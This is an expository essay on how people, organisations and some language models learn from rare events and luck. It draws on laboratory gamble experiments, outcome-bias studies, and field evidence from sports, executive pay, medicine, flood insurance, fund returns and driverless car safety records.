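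Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled the raw data from later experiments of this kind, with more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They estimated the gap at 9.7 percentage points, or 13.4 on a second measure based on how well a standard theory of choice from stated odds predicts each group's choices. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, but close to zero on the first measure when both were risky. Four of the six original problems included a certain option, which helps to explain why the original estimate was so high.

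### Small samples and recent draws

The simplest explanation for the gap is that many people never see the rare event. The students in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment drew a median of 15 payoffs per problem, about seven from each option. Eighteen of the 25 students who sampled the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 never saw that payoff. In the problem with a 10% chance of losing 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its odds implied chose the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least that often.

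The pooled data show the same pattern. People drew a median of 20 payoffs, and in 36% of cases at least one possible payoff never appeared. When a payoff was missing, people typically chose the option with the higher average in their own sample 89% of the time, against 66% when they had seen every payoff. So most people with incomplete samples chose sensibly given what they had seen, like the six in ten learners who try R fifty times without a disaster and prefer it to S.

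*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes a dispute over what explains the discrepancy. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that unrepresentative samples account for it, while the original experimenters thought that decisions from experience needed their own theory.

Wulff and colleagues found that unrepresentative samples are the largest cause of the gap but not the only one. Experiments that reduced or removed sampling error, for instance by making everyone draw 100 times, still produced an average gap of 14.8 points. A gap also appeared in five of six problems when the analysis included only people whose samples closely matched the true odds. The cause of this remaining gap is unclear. Twelve analyses estimated that people gave too little weight to the rare events they had seen, and 14 estimated that they gave too much.

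Another proposed cause is that people rely on their latest draws, which seldom include a rare event. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws from each option into an earlier and a later half. Students' final choices favored the option with the higher average in the later half 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier half. In the pooled data, the difference is only about five percentage points, and there is none when the experimenter fixes the number of draws.

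That exception suggests that forgetting may not be responsible. Someone who stops sampling as soon as one option has had a good run will end with draws that favour the option they choose, even if they remember every draw perfectly. Wulff and colleagues showed that such stopping rules can produce the effect. They also considered that people who must decide when to stop may re-evaluate the options after every draw, which would give recent draws more influence. The data did not settle which explanation is correct.

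### Avoiding an option after a loss

When sampling is free, people have no reason to avoid an option that has just paid badly. In other experiments, every click earns or loses money, so people pay to learn about a bad option. The hot stove effect can then keep them away from an option that paid badly only by chance.

Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, used a problem in which the hot stove effect and reliance on small samples work in opposite directions. One button paid 4 points with 80% probability and nothing otherwise, and the other always paid 3. People who rely on a few draws will usually see the risky button pay more and prefer it, while people who avoid it after a zero will choose it too little. In earlier experiments by Barron and Erev, people chose the risky button 63% of the time, which suggested that small samples mattered more. Fujikawa's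 42 students in Kyoto each made 400 choices and picked the risky button 48% of the time. He concluded that the hot stove effect was about as strong as reliance on small samples.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the averages suggest. The students varied so much that the figure of 48% has a standard error of about five points, and it is compared with results from different people in a different laboratory. In Fujikawa's table of individual results, 24 of the 42 students chose the risky button more than half the time, while eight chose it at most 14 times in 400. Two of those eight never pressed it, so they cannot have been avoiding it because of disappointing results.

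A better test varies whether people also see what the other button would have paid. If they do, avoiding that button no longer prevents them from learning about it. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, randomly assigned 525 people to see either both payoffs or only the payoff from the button they chose. One button always paid 250, and in one version the other paid 500 or nothing with equal probability. People chose the risky button 44% of the time when they saw both payoffs and 38% when they saw only one. The difference is in the direction the hot stove effect predicts, but it is modest.

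In another version, the probability of winning 500 rose from 1% to 100% over 100 trials, so the risky button became the better choice halfway through. People chose it 35% of the time. When the probability fell from 100% to 1% instead, they chose it 55% of the time, although it was the better choice for just as long. People were slow to return to an option that had improved even when the screen showed its payoff on every trial, so a lack of information can't fully explain why bad first impressions last.

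### Rarer events and higher stakes

Events in these experiments are rare only by laboratory standards. Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, whereas R has a disaster in 1% of trials. Someone who draws from R seven times has a 93% chance of seeing no disaster. The gap widens as the rare event becomes rarer, at least when the alternative is certain, but the experiments provide little direct evidence about risks far below 1%.

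The sums are also small. The worst loss in the Haifa experiment was 64 cents, and each student received $4.50 for taking part. People search more when more is at stake. In an experiment by Hau and colleagues, which Wulff and colleagues include, multiplying the payments by ten raised the typical number of draws from 11 to 33, but a gap of 13 points remained. Someone who drew 33 times from R would still have a 72% chance of never seeing the disaster.

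Even with higher payments, these experiments lack some features of real disasters. No participant goes bankrupt or drowns, so every record continues after the worst result. The buttons also have no labels, while a captain can inspect the hull, ask other captains and read accident reports. Experiments with unmarked buttons can show how people use a short record when they have no other information, but not how much weight they would give it if they had more.

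### Rating a decision after seeing its result

In the experiments described so far, participants had to learn the odds. Baron and Hershey told participants the odds and asked them to judge someone else's decision. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes pain and has forced him to stop working. Surgery would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. Participants read one version in which the operation succeeded and another in which the man died, placed well apart in the questionnaire. They rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

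| Decision | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |

In this first experiment, which had 20 participants, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 across all the medical cases. Near the end, Baron and Hershey began asking participants whether outcomes ought to count. Seven of the eight they asked said no, but those seven showed the bias too. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 692 people and found a larger bias, about three quarters of a standard deviation. It also appeared among participants who said outcomes should not count.

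An outcome can still be legitimate evidence of what the decision-maker knew, or of the odds in future cases. The experiments try to rule out both uses by stating the probabilities and saying that the decision-maker had no other relevant information. But participants may not have believed this. They may have suspected, for instance, that the physician had ignored a warning sign.

Later experiments made that suspicion harder to defend. In one, participants read about a man who chose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the gamble. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated choosing the gamble at 7.5 after a win and −6.5 after a loss. They also rated taking the $200 at 9.3 if the gamble would have won and 15.1 if it would have lost. This bias can't be a reasonable inference about hidden information, because the man could know nothing useful about a fair roulette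 wheel beyond the stated odds.

Some of the effect in the medical cases may have come from such an inference. In another experiment, participants were told that the physician did not perform the operation, had no control over who did, and had no more information than the participants had. Ratings from people who thought that outcomes should count were excluded. Four of the pairs of cases had also appeared in an earlier experiment without these precautions. For those pairs, the average difference in ratings between good and bad outcomes was about 6 points in the earlier experiment and 3 in the later one. The groups had only 41 and 29 people, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

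In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, the worse decision had the better outcome. A student draws a card from each of two decks in turn, and a red card wins $20. The ordinary deck is half red, and the mystery deck has an unknown share of red cards. Suppose the student starts with the mystery deck and then switches. Switching is questionable after a red card, which suggests that the mystery deck has many red cards, but it makes sense after a black one, so a student who loses the first draw makes the better second choice. Yet after reading that the student had won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. When the student had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

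### Attributing results to someone else

People also have to decide how much a result reveals about their own choices. Dorfman, Bhui, Hughes and Gershman (2019), in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, studied this in two experiments with 80 and 255 participants, who chose repeatedly between two mines that produced either gold or worthless rocks. In one territory a hidden bandit sometimes replaced gold with rocks, and in another a hidden tycoon sometimes left extra gold. Participants knew what each agent did but not when it had intervened. They learned less from rocks than from gold in the bandit's territory, and less from gold than from rocks in the tycoon's.

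Dorfman and colleagues explained this with a Bayesian model. After each result, it calculates the probability that the result came from the mine and not from the agent, and learns in proportion:

change in estimate = learning rate × P(the mine caused the result) × (result − estimate),

where gold counts as 1 and rocks as 0. Suppose the bandit intervenes on 30% of trials and the learner thinks that a mine gives gold half the time. Rocks then come from the bandit with probability 0.3 and from the mine with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The probability that the mine caused them is 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, so rocks change the estimate only about half as much as gold, which must have come from the mine.

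If the mine really gives gold half the time, the learner sees gold on only 35% of trials. A plain average would put the mine's value at 0.35, while the model settles at the correct 0.5. Learning more from good results than from bad ones can therefore be reasonable, although it looks like optimism.

The correction works only if the learner already has a sound estimate of how often the bandit intervenes. A mine with no bandit that gives gold 35% of the time produces the same record, and someone who wrongly believed there was a bandit would overvalue it. The participants could rely on the experimenter's description of the agents, but a captain has no such description. Suppose the captain believes that R causes a disaster on 0.1% of voyages and that sabotage causes one on 1%. By the same calculation, the captain will put the chance that R caused any given disaster at only 9%. If there is no sabotage,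 the captain will learn far too little from each loss.

### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff, among others, to judge a manager who had not investigated a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of how it happened to face the sun. In a third, the mission failed. People rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the untroubled success, and much lower after the failure.

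They also tested whether escapes encourage risk. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive when a severe storm was almost certain. The storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three quarters of the participants who learned that the rover had driven through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of those without that information. Both groups put the danger at 40%, so those who knew of the escapes had become more willing to accept the same risk rather than concluding that storms were safer.

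If the 40% figure is right, the earlier escapes are irrelevant. They would matter if the figure were uncertain, and whether they should reassure or alarm people would then depend on what was uncertain. For the boat that takes on water, the risk of disaster is the probability of a leak multiplied by the probability that a leak ends in disaster. A leak followed by a safe return raises the estimated probability of a leak but lowers the estimated probability that a leak ends in disaster.

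Suppose the captain's initial estimate is 10% for each, so the overall risk is 1%. An uncertain estimate can be represented by a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has the same weight as ten earlier cases.

| What the captain is uncertain about | Estimated risk after a dry voyage | Estimated risk after a leak and a safe return |
|---|---|---|
| Only how often leaks occur | 0.91% | 1.82% |
| Only how often leaks end in disaster | 1.00% | 0.91% |
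| Both | 0.91% | 1.65% |
| Neither | 1.00% | 1.00% |

An escape is therefore evidence of safety if everyone already knew the hazard was common and the question was whether the boat could withstand it, but evidence of danger if the hazard itself is news. The spacecraft manager's escape was evidence of danger because it showed that the flaw was real and that only the position of the sun had prevented a failure. Recording it as a success is like treating a voyage with a leak as a dry one, which in the third row of the table means lowering the estimated risk to 0.91% when it should rise to 1.65%.

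### Language models on the same tasks

Researchers have begun to give language models the same kinds of gambles. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024. Each participant, human or model, made 100 choices between the same two options and saw both payoffs after each choice. The models received their history either as an ongoing chat or as a full list in every prompt.

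In one task, the gamble gained 1 with 90% probability and otherwise lost 10. In another, it lost 1 with 90% probability and otherwise gained 10. The alternative always gave 0, so on average the first gamble was slightly worse and the second slightly better.

| | Chose the gamble with a rare loss | Chose the gamble with a rare gain |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 49% |
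| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 16% |

Both people and models usually picked the option that was worse on average, as if the rare event hardly mattered, but they reached these choices in different ways. After the gamble lost 10, the models nearly always avoided it on the next trial and then went straight back to it. Across four tasks, a rule that picks whichever option paid more on the previous trial matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and format, and 67% of people's. In the first task, that rule would take the gamble 90% of the time, the same rate as GPT-4o mini with the full list.

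People responded to the rare loss in a more complicated way. They were least cautious three trials after it, then gradually became more cautious again, as if they expected another loss. Similar averages therefore don't show that a model learns as people do, and a researcher who used these models to predict how people respond after a disaster would be wrong.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 language models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. Participants either read the odds or saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Since nobody chose what to sample or when to stop, this design excludes the hot stove effect and optional stopping.

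The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much as someone calculating expected payoffs would, with correlations of 0.86 or more, and their choices changed only modestly when a list replaced the stated odds. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5, and their choices changed greatly. Their choices also depended on the order of the options and on whether the problem was framed in terms of gains or losses. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for most of the difference between the groups.

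People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the calculator's. Ge and colleagues think this is probably because they selected gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Unlike the models, people chose more like the calculator when they saw a list instead of the odds.

But even a list of 100 payoffs from R contains no disasters 37% of the time. A model with no other information would then choose R over S, however accurate its arithmetic.

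## Field studies of people and organisations

Experimenters can set the odds in a laboratory, but nobody knows them exactly in the field, so researchers there look for results that luck must have decided. They compare performances that were almost identical but ended differently, or they use an outside event that nobody in the organisation could influence. Reacting to such a result is an error only if the result contained no useful information, and researchers spend much of their effort ruling out the possibility that it did.

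### Near-identical performances

In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied football shots that hit the post or crossbar, comparing players whose shots went in with players whose shots did not. Their data, described in an article for The Conversation, include 2,387 such goals and 10,679 such misses. They matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 cm of the same spot, and found no visible difference in skill or performance between the two groups of players. Yet the scorers received much higher ratings from journalists and more playing time in their next match.

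A goal is normally evidence of skill. Suppose a coach thinks a player's scoring rate is equally likely to be 15% or 10% of shots. One goal raises the probability of the higher rate from 0.5 to 0.6. But if the coach saw the ball hit the post, and 18% of such shots go in whoever takes them, then whether the ball went in after hitting the post is not evidence about the player.

The journalists' ratings may be defensible if they were meant to measure what a player added to the score, since a lucky goal adds as much as any other. The extra playing time is harder to justify, because Gauriot and Page found that the scorers did not play better afterwards or have better prospects in the next match. According to UTS (2019), Page's university, a lucky goal helped up-and-coming players more than established ones. This is what would happen if coaches mistook the goal for evidence of skill, since new evidence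 counts for more when a player's record is short.

In baseball, a long hit that just clears the outfield wall is a home run, while one that falls slightly short may be caught for an out. Yashiki (2025), in *Overrewarding Luck and Lucky Streak*, used radar data from 2015 to 2019 to find 15,703 hits that landed within 20 feet of the wall, of which 8,449 were home runs and 7,254 were outs. The two groups of batters had nearly the same age, experience and batting records, and had been equally likely to start the previous game. Those who hit home runs were about five percentage points more likely to start the next game. The gap shrank over time but lasted at least ten games. It was larger for white players than for players from racial minorities, and smaller under experienced managers.

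Yashiki left out uncaught balls that fell short of the wall, so the comparison is between the best and worst results of a long hit. The home runs may also have travelled slightly further. But a few extra feet add little evidence about a batter who has already come to the plate about 200 times that season, and can't reasonably explain a gap of five points.

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, looked at coaches judging their own decisions. Professional basketball coaches choose five players to start each game. In data from over 20,000 games, they were 17% more likely to change those players after a close loss than after a close win, as Price explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. Teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had almost the same share of wins over the five games before and the five games after, so the result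 said little about which line-up was better. (Another account, from the economists' university, BYU, gives a bigger difference, with changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses.)

The economists also used opponents' free throws as a source of luck within the game, since the coach's team cannot block them. A team takes about 25 free throws a game and makes about 75% of them, but betting odds do not predict its success rate on a given night. When opponents made 80% instead of 70%, a difference of about 2.5 points, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters in the next game. The effect is small, but the opponents' free-throw shooting should not affect the choice at all.

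The jump between narrow losses and narrow wins shows that coaches treat equivalent games differently, but it doesn't show which treatment is wrong. Coaches may change too much after losing or too little after winning, and the economists think they do both. They estimated that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season, which suggests that the reaction to losing is at least part of the mistake.

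Later studies have supported the finding. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same jump in men's and women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League. The journal version adds that the bias has weakened over time in some cases. Yashiki mentions better data and analysis as a possible reason, which would also fit the smaller bias among experienced baseball managers. In laboratory experiments, Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, likewise found that people attribute success and failure too strongly to skill or effort.

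### Dismissing a football manager

A football club deciding whether to dismiss its manager can look at several matches, but their results still depend a lot on luck. Analysts try to remove some of that luck by calculating expected goals. They estimate each shot's probability of scoring from thousands of earlier shots taken from similar positions, then add up the probabilities. If goals follow a Poisson distribution, a team with 1.5 expected goals against an opponent's 1.0 wins 49% of the time, draws 26% and still loses 25%. With three points for a win and one for a draw, its performance was worth an average of 1.72 points.

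van Ours (2025), in *For What It's Worth*, applied this method to 264 replacements of managers during a season in the top English, French, German, Italian and Spanish leagues, from 2017/18 to 2024/25. He related the rate of replacement to three quantities:

- how far the club's points since the start of the season differed from what bookmakers' odds had implied;
- the points its play had deserved in the last three matches;
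- the points it had actually won in those three matches.

In every league, clubs that had disappointed over the season were more likely to replace their managers. Actual points from the last three matches also mattered in every league, with season disappointment and the points that recent play deserved held fixed. The deserved points had a clear effect only in Germany. Van Ours concludes that clubs respond to luck. This conclusion is not certain, because expected goals assume an average player takes each shot. If a team keeps wasting good chances because its forwards are poor, its results reflect that weakness but its expected goals do not.

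*Does Performance Pressure Accentuate Outcome Bias?* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by measuring luck by injuries to opposing players, which a manager cannot control and a club can easily find out about. These injuries still affected dismissals. The effect was stronger when the manager was under pressure, and bad luck accounted for most of that increase.

Clubs tend to dismiss managers at the end of a bad run, when luck is likely to have been worse than usual, so results should improve whatever they do. A dismissal therefore often looks successful afterwards. In van Ours's data, clubs that replaced a manager when recent results were no better than the team's play deserved went on to win between 0.24 and 0.42 more points per match, depending on the league. But the clubs made up almost none of their deficit against the bookmakers' expectations, which averaged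 between 3.9 and 5.2 points at the time of replacement and between 4.1 and 4.8 points at the end of the season.

That comparison doesn't quite prove that the new managers had no effect, because bookmakers can raise their expectations when a better manager arrives. In another paper, van Ours compared the results with an estimate of what would have happened without a replacement, and found that results would have improved anyway.

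Flepp and Franck (2021), in *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, also used expected goals to separate dismissals after poor play from dismissals after bad luck. They compared the clubs with others that had similar records but kept their managers. Dismissals after poor play improved results, while dismissals after bad luck did not. Replacing a manager can therefore be a reasonable response to a bad run if the club checks whether the team played badly. Van Ours suggests that clubs may neglect this check because they have to satisfy supporters and others who judge by results. If so, directors may dismiss a manager after bad luck even when they recognise it as luck.

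### Executives and the oil price

No American chief executive controls the world oil price, but it strongly affects an oil company's profits. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, used it to test Holmstrom's theory of pay. In their model, performance is

p = a + δo + u,

where a is the executive's contribution, o is luck that shareholders can observe, such as the oil price, and u is luck they cannot observe. By Holmstrom's reasoning, the best contract pays a fixed amount plus a share of p − δo, which leaves out the oil price.

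They first estimated how much of each company's performance the oil price predicted and then how much pay changed with that predicted part. The data covered 50 large American oil companies between 1977 and 1994, with 827 company-years.

| Cause of the improvement | Rise in pay per percentage point of accounting return | Rise in pay per 1% of shareholder wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.82% | 0.38% |
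| Oil price | 2.15% | 0.35% |

Pay thus rose about as much with lucky gains in shareholder wealth as with gains in general. But the estimates for luck are imprecise. The ranges within two standard errors of them run from 0.07% to 4.2% for accounting returns and from 0.01% to 0.69% for wealth. Both ranges only narrowly exclude zero, so boards could have filtered out most of the luck. The companies also all faced the same oil price, so the estimates are based on only 18 yearly prices.

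Two other measures of luck gave the same result in data on 792 large corporations from 1984 to 1991. One was exchange-rate movements, which change how much foreign competition a company faces. The other was the average performance of the company's industry, which Bertrand and Mullainathan consider more questionable.

They attribute pay for luck to what they call skimming, in which executives have enough influence over their boards to set much of their own pay, and shareholders are less likely to object when profits are high. They doubt that boards simply mistake luck for skill. If skimming is the cause, pay should follow luck less closely in companies with stronger oversight. An additional large shareholder on the board did reduce pay for luck, by 23% to 33%.

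Davis and Hausman (2018), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, repeated the oil study with 78 companies from 1992 to 2016. When oil prices raised a company's value by 10%, executive pay rose by about 2%. The effect was larger at companies with more insiders on the board. Pay also rose more when oil prices went up than it fell when they went down. This suggests that boards were not merely confusing the oil price with skill, since that mistake should have affected pay equally in both directions.

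Other economists have offered reasons why a board acting for shareholders might still pay for luck. When oil is expensive, companies expand and may need more effort from their executives. Rival companies may also offer more, so a board has to match them to keep its executives. Davis and Hausman review work that explains the asymmetry by this competition, since a board has reason to raise pay when rivals pay more but less reason to cut it when they pay less. They also cite Cremers and Grinstein, who found that oil and gas companies hire few executives from outside, which makes competition a weaker explanation in that industry.

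Another defence, in the LSE Business Review, is that a bonus that varies with luck can still reward effort when the company promises it informally. A company can often refuse to pay a bonus it promised without a contract, but refusing damages its relationship with the executive. If good luck today means high profits later, that relationship is worth more, so the company can credibly promise a larger bonus.

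Davis and Hausman conclude that they cannot sharply separate these explanations from skimming, and both may be at work at the same time. The oil studies are good evidence that executives are paid for luck, but poor evidence about whether anyone misjudged it.

### Doctors after a bad outcome

Coaches and boards see results every week or every year, but doctors sometimes have to learn from outcomes that few of their patients have. Warfarin, for example, prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it occasionally causes severe bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) used Ontario health records to identify 530 doctors who had a patient admitted to hospital with such a bleed. It compared the other patients each doctor treated in the 90 days before the bleed with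 those treated in the 90 days after.

The odds that a patient received warfarin were 21% lower after the bleed (95% confidence interval from 38% lower to no change). Prescriptions of an unrelated heart drug did not change, so the doctors had not become more reluctant to prescribe in general. They also did not prescribe more warfarin after a patient who was not taking it had a stroke.

How much one bleed should change a doctor's estimate of the risk depends on how much the doctor already knows. If that knowledge is equivalent to 1,000 patient-years with 20 bleeds, a rate of 2%, one more bleed in one more patient-year raises the estimate only to 2.1%. If it is equivalent to 50 patient-years with one bleed, also a rate of 2%, the estimate nearly doubles to 3.9%. Clinical trials had already measured the risk in thousands of patients, so 2.1% is the better estimate of the risk from the drug itself.

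A doctor could still learn something that the trials did not measure. Warfarin needs regular blood tests and dose changes, and a bleed may be a sign that the practice manages these badly. But a stroke may likewise be a sign that the doctor withholds the drug too often, and doctors did not respond to strokes. This suggests that something besides learning was involved. Doctors may feel more responsible for harm caused by a drug they prescribed than for harm that a drug they withheld might have prevented.

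Singh (2021), in *Heuristics in the delivery room*, studied how doctors choose between vaginal and caesarean delivery, either of which can lead to harm. In records of about 86,000 births, doctors whose last patient had complications with one method were more likely to use the other for the next patient. The shifts were only a few per cent, but they occurred even though the next patient was a different woman with her own medical needs.

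An experienced obstetrician has seen hundreds of births, so by the same arithmetic one more complication should barely change the estimated risk of either method. The doctors' choices look more like a rule of staying with whatever worked last time and switching after a failure, which also matched most of the language models' choices between gambles. The switching may also reflect a temporary loss of confidence in their own skill, which the birth records cannot measure.

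### Flood insurance

Homeowners have even fewer cases to learn from than doctors, since a large flood may strike a town only once in a lifetime. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, combined records of large regional floods in the United States with the number of flood insurance policies in each community. The number of policies per person was steady before a flood, rose by about 9% in the year after, and then gradually returned to its earlier level after about nine years.

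Some increase is reasonable for people who are unsure of the risk, but the decline is harder to explain. A homeowner who starts with a Beta(1, 99) prior puts the chance of a flood at 1% a year. A flood raises that estimate to 2/101, or 1.98%. Nine dry years then lower it only to 2/110, or 1.82%, and it would take 99 dry years to return to 1%.

Gallagher found that the pattern fitted a learner who updates by Bayes' rule but forgets old floods or never hears of them. If a homeowner remembers only the last few years, a flood has a large effect on their estimate of flood risk at first and none later. The same can happen without anyone forgetting, if people who lived through the flood move away and the buyers of their houses know nothing about it. Each buyer's estimate could be reasonable given what they know, even though the community has lost information it once had.

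Homeowners also learned from floods elsewhere. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with flooded ones, flood insurance take-up rose about a third as much as in the flooded communities. Some of the increase in flooded communities may not reflect learning, because federal rules require some households that accept disaster aid to buy flood insurance. These households may later drop their policies without having changed their minds about the risk.

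### A simulated world without skill

These studies all examine reactions to one result or a short run of results. With thousands of long records, researchers can instead test whether the best records are better than luck alone would produce. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) does this for more than 3,000 American share funds, using monthly returns from 1984 to 2006.

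They measured each fund by its alpha, the average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with the same exposure to the market and to certain kinds of share, such as those of small companies. They then built an artificial world in which no fund had any skill:

1. Subtract each fund's estimated alpha from all its monthly returns. Its average performance is now exactly zero, but its good and bad months remain.
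2. Draw months at random, with repeats, until there are as many as in the original period. Use the same months for every fund.
3. Estimate every fund's alpha again and divide it by its standard error, so that short and volatile records don't dominate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and compare the results with the real ones, from the worst funds to the best.

Using the same months for every fund matters because funds own many of the same shares and tend to be lucky at the same time. If the simulation treated their luck as independent, it would misstate how many good records can appear at once.

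After costs, most real funds did worse than their counterparts in the simulation, where every fund had zero alpha after costs, meaning just enough skill to cover its fees and trading. Few managers seemed to have even that much skill, and only the very best funds had results close to those that luck produced in the simulation. When Fama and French added the fees back, both the best and the worst funds were more extreme than in the simulation. Some managers had real skill and others had negative skill, but most investors paid more for their managers' skill than it earned.

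The results before fees matched a spread in true alpha with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. Suppose the luck in a fund's yearly alpha has a standard deviation of 5%. Over ten years, the standard deviation of the luck in its average alpha is 5%/√10, or 1.58%, so the shrinkage formula gives the record a weight of 0.38. A fund that beat its benchmark by 3% a year before fees therefore has an expected alpha of about 1.15%, and a 1% fee takes nearly all of that. An investor who moves money to the fund has good reason to think better of its manager, but not to expect another 3% a year.

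Harvey and Liu (2022) later argued that the test too often misses real skill. A fund with a short record may contribute very few months to a simulated history, which can make its estimated alpha extreme. The luckiest simulated funds then look too good, so real skill may fail to stand out. Harvey and Liu also found that an earlier method, by Kosowski and colleagues, detects skill when there is none. The dispute affects estimates of how many funds earn back their costs, but not the conclusion that most don't.

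No version of the test can detect a risk that hasn't yet produced a loss, because the simulation draws only from past months. The option-selling fund that Foster and Young describe could therefore pass it.

### Payment for bearing tail risk

Hedge funds have more freedom than ordinary funds to use such strategies. Jiang and Kelly (2012), in *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, examined how much of their return is payment for accepting rare losses. They needed a measure of tail risk that did not require waiting for crashes, so they pooled the daily returns of thousands of individual shares. For each month they took the worst returns, those below a threshold *u*, and calculated

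λ = average of ln(return/u).

λ estimates ξ, the shape parameter from extreme value theory, so a higher λ means more tail risk. A single share has only about 20 returns in a month, but the whole market has enough bad returns to estimate λ every month.

Jiang and Kelly found that when tail risk rose by one standard deviation, hedge funds as a group lost the equivalent of about 2.9% a year. Funds that tended to lose when tail risk rose earned over 6% a year more on average than those that tended to gain, even after adjusting for the usual explanations of hedge-fund returns. They interpret part of the return as the premium for selling insurance against disasters.

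On this interpretation, the extra 6% is more like the income of a flood insurer, which earns premiums in dry years and pays claims after a flood, than the result of luck or skill in choosing investments. An investor who understands this may reasonably accept the risk, but has little reason to pay a manager a fifth of the profits for talent. The size of the premium is also uncertain, because the estimate depends on how many crashes occurred during the period.

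## The records of driverless cars and language models

Investors can't produce more market crashes to learn from, but a driverless car company can drive more miles, and the developer of a language model can test it on millions of queries before release. Under the zero-failure bound, both still need about 3/p trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of p.

### How many miles would be enough

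*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this bound to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet, one of the largest at the time, had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

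Less serious outcomes take far fewer miles, but showing a modest improvement takes far more.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column gives the distance at which cars that really are 20% safer have an 80% chance of passing the test. In each row, they would have about 99 failures over that distance. The test needs that many because chance alone changes a count of 99 by about ten, and a 20% improvement is only a little more than twice that.

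Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. But Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and argued that widespread deployment would be the true test.

### What 270 million driverless miles settle

That test is now under way. In September 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo published an analysis of the more than 270 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver through the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse.

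The first two figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo's cars. Chance would typically move a count of 185 by about 14, so luck can't explain a gap of 841. The main remaining uncertainty is whether 1,026 is the right number to compare with.

Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, which exclude motorways. Its benchmark is about 380 injury crashes per 100 million miles, five times the national rate of 77 reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo's own rate, about 68, is only slightly below that national rate. The national rate counts injured people instead of crashes, includes rural roads and motorways, and leaves out unreported injuries. City streets are the fairer comparison for city taxis, but the choice of benchmark affects the size of the improvement much more than chance does. The benchmark would still have to be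 more than five times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

These are the company's own figures. Quartz (2026), reporting on an earlier version that covered 220 million miles, noted that the research had passed peer review and that federal safety authorities receive the fleet's crash data. It also noted a limitation analysts had raised, that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

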